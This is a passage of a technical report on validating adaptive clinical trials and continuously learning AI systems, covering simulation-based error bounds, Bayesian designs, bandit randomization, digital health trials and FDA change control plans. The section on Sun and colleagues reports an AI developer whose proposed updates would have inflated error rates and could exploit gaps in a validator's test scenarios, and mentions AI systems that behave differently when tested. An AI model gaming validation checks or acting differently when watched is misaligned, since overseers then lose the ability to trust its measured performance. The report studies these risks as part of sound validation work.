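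Simulating only the case where a drug never works can also miss the highest error rate. Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, examined a basket trial, which tests one drug in several groups of patients. The trial had four groups of 35 patients and used a Bayesian model that let the results in each group influence the estimates for the others. The model's settings came from a published design whose creators had tuned them to give few false positives if the drug worked in no group. If the drug worked well in some groups, however, the model raised the estimates for the remaining groups, and the upper limit on the chance of at least one false positive reached 60%.

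### Turning a grid into a proof

Yang and colleagues also found a way to cover the gaps between grid points. Two scenarios with nearly equal response rates produce nearly the same data, so no event can be much more likely in one than in the other. A false positive is an event like any other, whatever rule the trial uses to decide. The error at a simulated point therefore limits the error nearby. For a normally distributed result, the limit is

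f(θ + v) ≤ f(θ)^(1 − 1/q) × exp((q − 1)v²/2),

where f(θ) is the error when the true effect is θ, v is the distance to the other point in standard errors, and q is any number above 1. The statistician picks the q that gives the lowest limit.

An ordinary one-sided test at the 2.5% level gives a false positive 1.36% of the time if the treatment is slightly harmful, with a true effect a quarter of a standard error below zero. From that rate alone, with q at about 12, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.73% on the error at an effect of zero, where the true error is 2.5%. With a finer grid, the gap between the bound and the true error becomes negligible.

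To cover a whole region, the statistician divides it into small tiles, simulates the trial at one point in each, and extends the result to the rest of the tile. The same simulations can set the success threshold. Suppose the statistician simulates 199,999 trials of a useless treatment and ranks their results. A real trial of a useless treatment is equally likely to take any of the 200,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 2.5% chance of beating the 5,000th most extreme simulated result. The statistician aims for slightly less than 2.5% at each simulated point, because the error rate may be higher elsewhere in the tile, and then uses the strictest threshold that any tile requires.

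Yang and colleagues did this for a trial with three treatments, a control and up to 800 patients. The trial could drop treatments at three interim analyses, then compare one remaining treatment with the control in a second stage. They wanted to keep the error rate within 2.5% wherever the four response rates lay between 27% and 73%. A uniform grid would have needed 281 trillion tiles, so they used small tiles only where the error was high, which cut the number to 38.6 million. The 960 billion simulated trials took five days on one graphics processor. The method's conservatism used only about 0.2 of the permitted 2.5 percentage points.

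The error was highest when the control and two of the treatments had response rates of about 62% and the third treatment had 27%. The bad treatment made the arms look less alike, so the model pooled them less, and the other two treatments were more likely to pass by chance. Few planners would have thought to simulate that case. When Yang and colleagues let the bad treatment's response rate fall below 27%, outside the region they had covered, the error rose to about 3.1%.

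The proof applies to the code that the trial will actually run, so it holds even if that code contains a mistake, and it would hold if a neural network decided when to drop a treatment. But it depends on the model that generates the patients, which here assumed independent patients and a constant response rate in each arm, so it does not cover a trial in which patients become healthier over time. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of unknown quantities, and four already required this much.

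Regulators have traditionally preferred mathematical proof to simulation. Yang and colleagues cite a 2018 account of the European regulator's position, under which a sponsor needs a special reason to use a design whose error only simulation can establish, especially if an alternative with a proof exists. They also report that the FDA asked for additional simulations in three of five case studies from a program for innovative designs. A proved limit on error across a region of scenarios could settle how many scenarios are enough, though the sponsor and regulator would still have to agree on the region and the model.

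### Whether Bayesian designs need a limit on type I error

The vaccine trial used a Bayesian probability to decide on success and a frequentist limit to set the threshold. Statisticians disagree about whether every Bayesian trial should do the same. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance that the agency issued in January and had apparently not finalized by early December, allows more than one approach. A typical Bayesian trial succeeds if

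Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. If the sponsor uses Bayesian methods mainly to run a complicated adaptive design, or the prior contains little information, the FDA considers it appropriate to choose c so that the type I error stays at 2.5%. But the prior may summarize real evidence, such as an earlier trial of the same drug. The sponsor and the agency can then agree to take the posterior probability at face value. If it is 98%, there is a 2% chance that the drug does not work, and they must decide whether that is small enough. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections of the bowel, after a trial whose main analysis included data from an earlier one.

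A limit on type I error can remove the benefit of borrowing evidence from an earlier trial. Suppose the earlier trial gave a Z of 2.0, and the sponsor combines it at full weight with a new trial of the same size. The combined Z reaches 1.96 if the new trial's own Z is at least 1.96 × √2 − 2.0, or 0.77. A useless drug would achieve that 22% of the time. To bring that error rate down to 2.5%, the sponsor would have to require a Z of 1.96 from the new trial alone, which means ignoring the earlier one.

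The 22% is a conditional error of the kind that Müller and Schäfer used to redesign trials partway through. If a sponsor always ran both trials and pooled them, a useless drug would pass 2.5% of the time overall, and stopping after a poor first trial would only lower that rate. So part of the disagreement is about whether to count repetitions of the new trial alone or of both trials together. The 2.5% limit no longer holds if the sponsor ran several early trials and borrowed only from the best one.

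Companies' incentives give regulators another reason to limit the error of the new trial by itself. Yang and colleagues point out that profits from an approved drug so far exceed the cost of a trial that companies might test poor candidates in the hope of a lucky result. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, the expected return is $25 million, so the company loses money on average. If the chance is 22%, the expected return is $220 million, and the company profits on average.

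The statistician Frank Harrell, however, argues that decision-makers need to know the probability that the drug being tested works, and that calibrating a Bayesian rule to long-run error rates causes confusion. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) summarizes this criticism and adds that it is still unclear how this calibration affects Bayesian decisions.

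Trials that do not limit type I error still need simulation. The statistician draws each simulated drug's true effect from a "design prior", simulates the trial, and reports what share of the drugs that passed were effective. The FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones, and keeping them separate from the prior used to analyze the trial. Otherwise the results would depend on the sponsor's beliefs being right.

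International regulators have not settled how Bayesian methods should be used. In a footnote to its draft, ICH describes its section on these methods as "not fully harmonized" and warns that their broad use may not be justified in every situation. For trials that borrow evidence, ICH wants simulations of what happens when the prior conflicts with the new data, as well as an analysis that uses no borrowed evidence.

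There is a good case for requiring calibration when the prior contains little information, as in the vaccine trial, because calibration then discards little information. But if the prior contains real evidence, a strict error limit on the new trial alone would discard that evidence, so the regulator has to judge the prior directly.

### Simulating an AI update loop

Suppose the company with the chest X-ray program retrains it every month and releases the new version if it passes a test. The company then monitors for missed cases of pneumonia and restores the old version if it finds too many. To estimate how often this process goes wrong, the company could code the whole process and run it on simulated patients. In one scenario, every retrained version might be slightly worse than the margin allows. In another, the program might work well until a hospital installs a new scanner. The company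 would report how often the simulated process released a harmful version, how long that version stayed in use and how often the process withdrew a good one. It would report these results separately for each scenario, because an average could hide a serious failure in one of them, as it could have in the basket trial.

Simulating every retraining may take too much computing time. With 100,000 simulated years and 12 retrainings a year, each scenario needs 1.2 million retrainings. If each takes a minute, that is more than two years on one machine, or about a week on 120. This is feasible for a small model, and researchers have built similar simulators for digital health trials. A company whose model takes days to retrain might manage only 100 simulated years, which would estimate an error rate of 2.5% to within about 3 percentage points. Simulation also fails if engineers choose the updates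 by judgment, because no code can represent those choices.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) avoids both difficulties by simulating each version of an AI agent instead of the whole loop. The agents analyze data and decide whether to reject a null hypothesis. Before a new version goes into use, a validator freezes it and runs it on freshly simulated data in a range of scenarios where the null hypothesis is true. The version passes only if the upper confidence limit on its type I error is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The required confidence level rises with each update, so the chance of ever releasing a version whose type I error exceeds 4.52% is at most 0.5%, however many updates there are. The type I error of any single decision is therefore at most 5%. As with a combination test, the guarantee does not depend on who chooses the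 updates or why.

They tested this on two agents. One decided whether a drug product is bioequivalent to a reference product, meaning that it delivers its active substance to the body in the same way. The other decided whether to launch new shopping app features after A/B tests. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in each run. The table shows how many of 20 runs released at least one version with an error above 5%.

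| How a new version gained release | Bioequivalence agent | A/B test agent |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 12 |
| Evidence that its power had increased | 20 | 19 |
| The same stored test data every time | 4 | 0 |
| Only settings from a list validated in advance | 0 | 0 |
| New simulations for each version | 0 | 0 |

The new simulations also allowed useful updates. The final versions had 82% and 96% of the power that the developer achieved with an oracle that knew each version's error and power almost exactly and accepted every useful valid update. With the fixed list, the figures were 52% and 80%, because the list could not include decision rules that the developer had not yet invented. In one run of the A/B test agent, the developer proposed checking the data every day, which raised the error to 17%, and the validator rejected the update. The developer then designed a rule close to a group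 sequential design, which allowed an early launch only for very small p-values and adjusted the threshold on the last day.

An AI developer that learns from its rejections may also find the gaps in a grid of scenarios. The original scenarios for the bioequivalence agent had 24, 36 or 48 participants. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues froze each version and then drew additional scenarios at random, and the validator rejected twelve updates that raised the error at other sample sizes. Four of these would have left the analysis unchanged at 24, 36 and 48. Yang and colleagues' method would not have closed this gap, because it covers the spaces between response rates, and a program can apply a different rule at 30 participants than at 36.

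Sun and colleagues also tested the released versions of the bioequivalence agent on scenarios that no validator had used. The error stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of the 690 scenarios. In the others it reached up to 5.8%, and in all of these, participants' chance of dropping out depended on their results. The guarantee assumes that real studies resemble the simulated ones and that the agent can't tell them apart, which may not hold for AI systems that behave differently when tested.

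### When the earlier policy produced the data

The X-ray company would probably base its simulated patients on its own records, which depend on which patients the current program flagged. Doctors examined the flagged patients, but the company learned about pneumonia in the others only if they became ill enough to return.

Suppose the current program misses five cases a month, most of them in patients who soon become seriously ill, so that four of the five come to light. The company restores the old version if ten or more missed cases come to light in a month. A harmful update then misses ten additional cases a month, all mild ones that the current program would have flagged. The company has to decide what share of these its simulator should count as coming to light. If missed cases come to light independently of one another, the results are as follows:

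| Share of the additional missed cases that come to light | Expected number of known missed cases per month | Chance of a rollback in any one month | Chance that the harmful version is still in use after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 76% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 9 | 41% | 20% |
| 20% | 6 | 8% | 77% |

A simulator fitted to the company's records would use 80%, the figure for the cases missed so far, and would suggest that the rollback rule works well. But mild cases may clear up or reach another clinic, so the true share could be much lower. All three rows fit the records equally well, because the current program flagged these patients, so nobody has seen what happens when they go home undiagnosed. A simulator can therefore reproduce every month of the company's history and still be badly wrong about the update.

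Simulation can still control error when some of its inputs are estimates. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) considers an experiment that tries two treatments and then gives everyone the one that looks better. If the treatments really differ, a simulation-based test keeps its type I error limit as the experiment grows, even though the simulator uses an estimate for one of the treatments. But that experiment has data on both treatments, and the X-ray company has none on the patients who matter most.

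The company could report all three rows and tune the rule for the worst one. If it restored the old version after seven known missed cases instead of ten, the 77% would fall to 22%, but it would also withdraw a good version in about 11% of months. It would do better to collect the missing data. If radiologists reread a randomly chosen half of the images that the program did not flag, and recognized pneumonia when they saw it, they would find about half of the additional missed cases even if none of those patients returned. Because the company would set this share itself, it would not need to estimate it from the old program's records.

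## Randomization that learns: the closest trial analogue of a learning policy

Most adaptive trials change only at a few planned interim analyses. With response-adaptive randomization, the chance that a new patient receives each treatment depends on how earlier patients fared, so the trial can change with every patient. A continuously learning AI system similarly uses past outcomes to decide what to do for the next person. Computer scientists call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the plays between trying each machine and returning to the one that has paid best. A bandit algorithm is a rule for dividing the plays that shifts towards options that have done well.

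### Thompson sampling with two treatments

The oldest such rule is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 and which is now very popular in machine learning. It assigns a patient to each treatment with a probability equal to the chance that the treatment is the best, given the results so far.

Suppose a trial compares treatments A and B, and that at the start every recovery rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible for both. The first patient has a 50% chance of getting A. If this patient gets A and recovers, the expected recovery rate for A rises to 2/3. There are still no data on B, so the chance that B's rate is lower than A's is also 2/3, and the next patient gets A with that probability. The trial might continue like this:

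| Patient | Treatment | Outcome | Chance that the next patient gets A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Recovers | 67% |
| 2 | B | Does not recover | 83% |
| 3 | A | Recovers | 90% |
| 4 | A | Does not recover | 80% |

An 80% preference for A is strong after only four patients. Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen suggested a milder version, which can take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%, giving A a 67% chance here. Investigators can also randomize equally for a while before they start adapting the probabilities.

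Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated trials of 200 patients in which one treatment worked for 25% of patients and the other for 35%. Thompson sampling produced 65 successes on average, compared with 60 for equal randomization and 70 if everyone had received the better treatment. But early bad luck can cause the algorithm to favor the worse treatment. In 14% of the simulated trials using Thompson sampling, over 20 more patients received the worse treatment than the better one, compared with 7% when a coin toss decided each assignment.

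### Why the ordinary analysis fails

In an ordinary trial, the number of patients on each treatment doesn't depend on how well those patients do. With a bandit algorithm it does, and this biases the observed success rates. Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients, and the algorithm gives it to a second patient only if the first one recovers. Half the time the first patient doesn't recover, and the observed rate stays at 0%. A quarter of the time both patients recover, and the rate is 100%. In the remaining quarter only the first recovers, and the rate is 50%. The average observed rate is therefore 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too low because the algorithm stops collecting data after a bad result, which leaves the low estimate in place, but collects more after a good one, which tends to bring the high estimate back towards the true rate.

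Robertson and colleagues give a general formula for this bias:

bias = −Cov(N, p̂) / E(N),

where N is the number of patients who receive the treatment, p̂ is their observed success rate, and Cov and E stand for covariance and average. In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the average N is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The bias shrinks as N grows. It can also affect the two arms unequally, so the estimated difference between them may be too large or too small.

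Significance tests can fail too. The usual Z test relies on a normal approximation, which is safe if the share of patients on each treatment settles at a fixed value between 0 and 1 as the trial grows. Thompson sampling doesn't guarantee this. If one treatment is better, nearly everyone eventually receives it. If the treatments are equally good, the share has no particular value to settle at, so one trial may end with 80% of patients on A and another with the same design may end with 30%. In one set of simulations with 100 patients and no real difference between treatments, a standard test gave a false positive about 9% of the time instead of 5% when patients were randomized by Thall and Wathen's method.

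### A false effect from a time trend

Those simulations assumed that patients at the end of the trial were like those at the start. If they differ, the error can be worse. Suppose treatments A and B work equally well. In the first half of a trial, 40% of patients recover on either one. Hospital care then improves, and 60% recover in the second half. The algorithm assigns half of the first 200 patients to each treatment, and by chance A does somewhat better. It then assigns 80% of the next 200 to A.

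| Patients | Recovered on A | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 45 of 100 (45%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Next 200 | 96 of 160 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All 400 | 141 of 260 (54%) | 59 of 140 (42%) |

After the first half, Z is 1.44, which is not significant. The second half shows no difference, yet the pooled comparison gives a Z of 2.31 and would count as a success. This is Simpson's paradox again, because most of A's patients arrived when everyone was doing better. Without the improvement in care, the pooled Z would have been about 1.1.

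*Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (2017) examined how large a trend has to be to inflate the false positive rate. With a steady rise of 24 percentage points over a trial of 100 patients, the rate for Thall and Wathen's method went from 9% to almost 15%. For an algorithm that puts more weight on giving each patient the better treatment, it went from 5% to almost 25%. A milder method designed to preserve power stayed just above 5%. The paper suggests that only changes of more than 25 points are a serious concern, but from these figures the problem appears to start well before that.

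Such a large change is rare in trials, though it might happen in one that runs during an epidemic. Trends are much more common in AI services, where users and their questions can differ between weekdays and weekends and can change after a news story or marketing campaign.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to compare patients only with others from the same period. In the example, the Z values for the two halves are 1.44 and 0. Combining them with equal weights by the inverse normal method gives 1.02, so the false effect disappears. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) proposes designs that change the randomization ratio only between blocks of patients, which suits them to this analysis.

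Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, apply the same idea to bandit algorithms that update after each batch of people. They calculate a standardized difference between the arms within each batch, add these up and divide by the square root of the number of batches. The algorithm sets its probabilities before a batch begins, so each batch is like a small ordinary trial. The result is therefore nearly normally distributed even if the overall split between the arms never settles, provided that every batch has enough people in both arms.

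Weighting can also correct the estimates. If a patient had a 20% chance of getting B and got it, the analysis counts that patient five times, to also represent the four similar patients who got A. In the example, this reduces the apparent benefit of A from 12 percentage points to 5, the average of the differences in the two halves. But a patient who had a 1% chance of getting the treatment they received would count 100 times, so a single recovery could change the result. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a second set of weights that limits how much each observation contributes to the variance. It also uses a model to predict each outcome, so that the weights apply only to the prediction errors. The resulting test statistic is close to normal in large samples.

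Re-randomization tests avoid the normal approximation. The statistician keeps the patients' outcomes fixed and in their original order, then reruns the assignment algorithm thousands of times. If the treatments are equivalent, each patient would have had the same outcome on either one, so these replays show what the algorithm could have produced by chance. The p-value is the share of replays with a result at least as extreme as the real one. Time trends don't invalidate the test, because every replay contains the same trend. But the test often has less power than a standard one, especially if the assignment probabilities vary a lot.

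Weighting and batch-by-batch analysis work only if the algorithm keeps trying every option. Many designers therefore set a minimum randomization probability. If it is 10%, no patient's weight exceeds ten, but some people will keep receiving the option that seems worse. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides confidence intervals for algorithms that take each person's circumstances into account, but these also require every option's probability to stay above zero. None of these methods work on records from an AI system that always takes the action it currently rates highest. The same problem arises when a developer tries to evaluate a new policy from old logs.

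In its draft guideline, ICH accepts response-adaptive randomization but is wary of it, mainly because of time trends. It expects the sponsor to specify and justify the procedure in advance and to explain how the analysis will handle such trends. As one approach, it accepts changing the randomization ratio at only one or a few interim analyses and combining the stages with weights fixed beforehand. It also mentions re-randomization tests, but warns that such a design may have less power than a fixed one. It discourages deterministic rules, such as repeating a treatment after each success and switching after each failure, because doctors could predict the next assignment.

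ICH raises two further concerns that apply equally to AI. An algorithm that adapts only to efficacy may assign too few people to a slightly less effective but much safer treatment, so nobody finds out that it was the better choice overall. The current randomization ratio also reveals which treatment is ahead, so the sponsor should not be involved in updating it.

### The ECMO trial

In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues published a trial in newborns with severe breathing failure. It compared conventional care with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The trial used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, staff draw a ball, give the treatment it represents, and return the ball. If the infant survives, they add a ball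 for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, they add one for the other.

The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional care and died. The next ten all received ECMO and survived, and by the last draw the urn held twelve balls for ECMO and one for conventional care.

A re-randomization test shows how hard this result is to interpret. With the outcomes held fixed, the sequence of treatments that occurred has a probability of

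1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 1/26,

or 3.8%. In another 1.3% of replays, all twelve infants receive ECMO. All eleven survivors are in the ECMO group in both cases, so the p-value based on the number of ECMO survivors is 5.1%. An ordinary exact test, which treats the split of eleven to one as if the investigators had planned it, gives 1/12, or 8.3%. But suppose the statistician counts only replays in which exactly one infant receives conventional care. That infant is the one who died in 62% of them, so the p-value is 62%.

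The last figure is so high because a death on conventional care adds a ball for ECMO, which makes further ECMO assignments more likely. Even if the treatments were equivalent, a split of eleven to one would usually arise this way. Whether 5% or 62% is right depends on whether the lopsided split counts as part of the evidence, and statisticians have disagreed about that.

Supporters of the trial can say that it worked as designed. Eleven of twelve critically ill infants received the treatment that seemed to be working, and all eleven lived. The split is also informative, since the urn filled with ECMO balls only because infants on ECMO kept surviving. Critics reply that the comparison rests on the single infant given conventional care, who may have been sicker than the others. In their view, the trial stopped collecting evidence on conventional care just when more was needed.

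The critics have the stronger argument about the evidence, although later trials showed that ECMO saves newborns' lives. The 1985 result convinced so few people that investigators ran a second trial with fixed randomization, so more infants had to receive conventional care anyway. According to Robertson and colleagues, the controversy discouraged response-adaptive randomization for about 20 years. One exception, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn but began with a period that guaranteed enough control patients. Similarly, giving each option a minimum probability of being chosen can help keep an AI system from abandoning a good option after one bad outcome.

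### When the algorithm is the treatment

In these trials, the algorithm was only a tool for comparing treatments and was not needed afterwards. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that in some digital health trials, the algorithm is part of the treatment. These trials use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a numerical reward which action to take in each situation. They are probably the closest thing in medicine to a test of a continuously learning AI product.

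HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, is the longest-running example. It uses a form of Thompson sampling to decide, five times a day, whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's situation. Its designers first ran a trial with 37 adults in which the app sent suggestions with a constant probability of 30%. They used the data to set the learning algorithm's prior and to build a simulator for testing candidate algorithms. Three trials of learning versions followed between 2019 and 2022, two in Seattle with 59 and 60 heart patients and one in Southern California with 79 overweight adults.

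A simulator based on one trial can be wrong about the next. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, found that people in the Seattle trials walked most around midday, while those in California, who took part after the pandemic began, were most active in the morning and late afternoon. This mismatch matters because designers want to commit to an algorithm before each trial rather than improvise later. Xu and colleagues trained a new simulator on about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers, then adjusted it using the HeartSteps trials and expert knowledge about the next group. It reproduced people's behavior over time better than simpler simulators, but nobody has yet shown that it leads designers to choose a better algorithm.

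The HeartSteps team has also gone back to fixed randomization to prepare for its next learning trial. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a three-month trial in which, twice a day, an app has a 50% chance of sending heart patients an activity suggestion. The team will use the data to build both the simulator and the prior. Because chance alone decides who gets a suggestion, the data show what happens with and without one in every situation, which the X-ray company's records in the earlier example could not.

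### Oralytics

Oralytics, an app connected to an electric toothbrush, shows in more detail what investigators can fix while an algorithm learns. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles each used it for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt encouraging the patient to brush well.

The investigators had to register the whole intervention in advance, including the algorithm. They fixed the information it could use, the reward formula, the statistical model, its prior and a schedule of weekly updates. Only the model's estimates, and therefore the probability of sending each prompt, could change during the trial.

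To choose the algorithm, the investigators simulated users based on an earlier study in which 32 people brushed for 28 days (*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*). They mainly wanted to know whether to learn a separate policy for each person or one policy from everyone's data. The shared policy did better in the simulations because each person would provide only 140 decisions to learn from. The investigators also ran a pilot with ten participants, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). After the trial, they built a new simulator from the real participants and repeated the comparison. The shared policy did better again, but the difference was too small to matter in practice (69.7 versus 69.4 seconds of good brushing).

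When participants share a policy, one participant's brushing affects the prompts that others receive later. Their results are therefore not independent, and a repeat of the trial might produce a different policy. To reduce this problem, the designers replaced the abrupt rule in standard Thompson sampling with a smooth one, so that small differences in the data would have less effect on the prompts.

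Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe how staff monitored Oralytics and MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use. They sorted possible faults into three levels of severity:

- Red faults could directly harm participants' experience, such as far too many prompts or a probability outside its permitted range.
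- Yellow faults affected the algorithm's data or operation, and triggered a backup procedure planned in advance.
- Green faults needed only documentation, so that analysts could allow for them later.

Neither algorithm sent an unreasonable number of prompts or left its permitted range, but ordinary software faults were common. The Oralytics algorithm went down twice, affecting 23 and 24 people, whose phones used a schedule of prompts stored earlier. If the system couldn't create a schedule, it sent each prompt with a 50% probability, which kept the data usable. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm, which then gave one participant a decision meant for another. An error limit calculated for the algorithm as designed would not have covered this mistake.

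### What the algorithms learned

A learning algorithm can appear to have discovered something when it has only reacted to noise. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) noticed that HeartSteps seemed to have learned that certain users responded to suggestions only in certain situations. To check such patterns, they proposed rerunning the algorithm many times on simulated users without the supposed effect. If similar patterns often appear in these runs, the original one may be due to chance.

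Trella and colleagues applied this check to 16 situations in Oralytics, with 500 simulated trials for each. The algorithm seemed to have really learned that prompts helped in the evening if people had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also seemed to have learned that prompts didn't help in the morning if people were already brushing well and using the app. In a third situation, its confidence that prompts worked grew just as it did in simulations where prompts had no effect. These findings are exploratory. With 16 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 56%.

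The algorithm also could not learn anything outside the choices its designers had given it. It decided whether to send a prompt, but the timing depended on the brushing times that participants had reported at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 48% of the half-days when a participant both received a prompt and brushed, they had brushed before the prompt arrived. Fixing the timing in advance made the trial easier to reproduce, but it also left this flaw in place for ten months.

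A follow-up trial now uses an algorithm that learns when each person usually brushes. Among the first 20 participants, 59% of the times it chose fell in the three hours before brushing, compared with 49% of the times people had reported. It did worse at choosing times in the hour before brushing, at 19% compared with 26%. Better timing also doesn't prove that people brush better.

The first Oralytics trial could not answer that question for the program as a whole, because every participant used the app. Randomizing individual prompts can show whether a prompt helps at a given moment, but not whether people would have done as well without the program. The follow-up is a randomized controlled trial with a planned 230 participants, due to finish in September 2027 according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

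A much larger trial in 2024 did compare a learning algorithm with alternatives. It randomly assigned 13,463 adult Fitbit users to receive no messages about physical activity, random messages, messages chosen by a fixed rule based on a survey, or messages chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm. After one month, the learning group gained 296 more steps a day than the group without messages and 218 more than the group with random messages. The second figure is the better measure of learning because both groups received messages. After two months, the learning group's lead over the group without messages was 210 steps a day. The main analysis included only 7,711 participants, so differences in who dropped out may have affected the results.

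This trial tested the learning algorithm as a whole, not any one version of its policy, so the investigators could use standard methods to compare the groups. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer cycle in which an algorithm learns during one deployment, people analyze the data and revise the algorithm, and the revised version learns during the next deployment. A revision can change the reward, the available actions or the learning rule, so evidence that the earlier algorithm worked does not necessarily apply to the new one.

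## Change control plans: pre-specification for AI medical devices

A manufacturer that changes an AI medical device usually has to apply to the regulator again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can replace these repeat applications. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without a new application. The changes are pre-specified, as in an adaptive trial, but they affect a product already in use.

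### From a discussion paper to a statute

The idea dates from the FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The few AI devices the agency had authorized by then were typically locked. To allow for devices that keep learning, the FDA separated the step in which the algorithm learns how to change its behavior from the step in which the new version goes into use, so a manufacturer can test the new version in between.

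The FDA thought it might need new legal powers to carry out the whole proposal, but it authorized the first plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress supplied the powers in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved does not need the new application it would otherwise require. The section covers all medical devices, not only those that use AI. It took effect without further regulations, as officials explained in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

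The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for AI. It changed little from a 2023 draft, as Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change*. The agency reissued it in August 2025, and that version still seems to be current in early December 2026. Like the FDA's guidance on adaptive trials, it is not binding, and manufacturers don't have to submit a plan.

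### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the planned changes, which the FDA wants to be few and specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve performance, accepting images from another make of scanner, and tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves.

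For each change, the modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result, release the update, tell users about it and monitor it afterwards.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include a single change, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. The nearest equivalent in an adaptive trial is the simulation report, but the guidance doesn't call for simulating a whole series of updates.

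The company with the chest X-ray program could plan a single change, retraining every three months to reduce false flags. Its protocol would state which hospitals supply the new images, who decides whether a patient had pneumonia, and how many missed cases are too many. Its impact assessment might warn that a version with fewer false flags could miss more pneumonia in children, and require a separate test for them.

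### A change plan beside a trial protocol

| | Adaptive trial protocol | PCCP |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Sample size, dose or patient group, within stated limits | Listed changes to the software, within the device's intended use |
| Data | New patients who meet stated criteria | New cases that meet stated criteria, with the test cases kept away from the developers |
| Test | One that stays valid despite the planned adaptations | A study design, metrics and statistical tests for each change |
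| Acceptance criterion | A threshold that keeps the type I error of the whole trial within alpha, usually a one-sided 2.5% | Criteria that the manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews, with no standard alpha |
| Action on failure | The sponsor cannot claim that the treatment works | The manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change, but may sometimes test again |
| Who judges the result | The regulator | The manufacturer |

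The last row probably shows the most important difference. A drug sponsor has to show the regulator its results before it can sell the drug. A manufacturer with a PCCP runs the test, decides whether the update passed, and keeps the records itself. It doesn't have to use an independent committee to keep the developers from seeing results too early.

Departing from a PCCP has heavier legal consequences than departing from a trial protocol, which weakens the sponsor's evidence. A device that departs from its PCCP generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. These penalties deter departures only if someone notices them, and the FDA doesn't routinely see each test before release.

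The rule for repeating a failed test is also looser than anything in a drug trial. If an update fails, the manufacturer looks for the cause and may repeat the test if the cause is unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, for example, a faulty disk corrupted the test images. But the people looking for the cause already know that the update failed, and they are unlikely to search as hard for corrupted images after a success. If a test has a 2.5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, repeating it once on new data after every failure raises that chance to 4.9%. A manufacturer could avoid most of this problem by checking the data before anyone sees the score.

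### What the guidance asks for statistically

One hypothetical example in the guidance is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. An update passes if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and if its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, is no more than a stated margin below the original version's.

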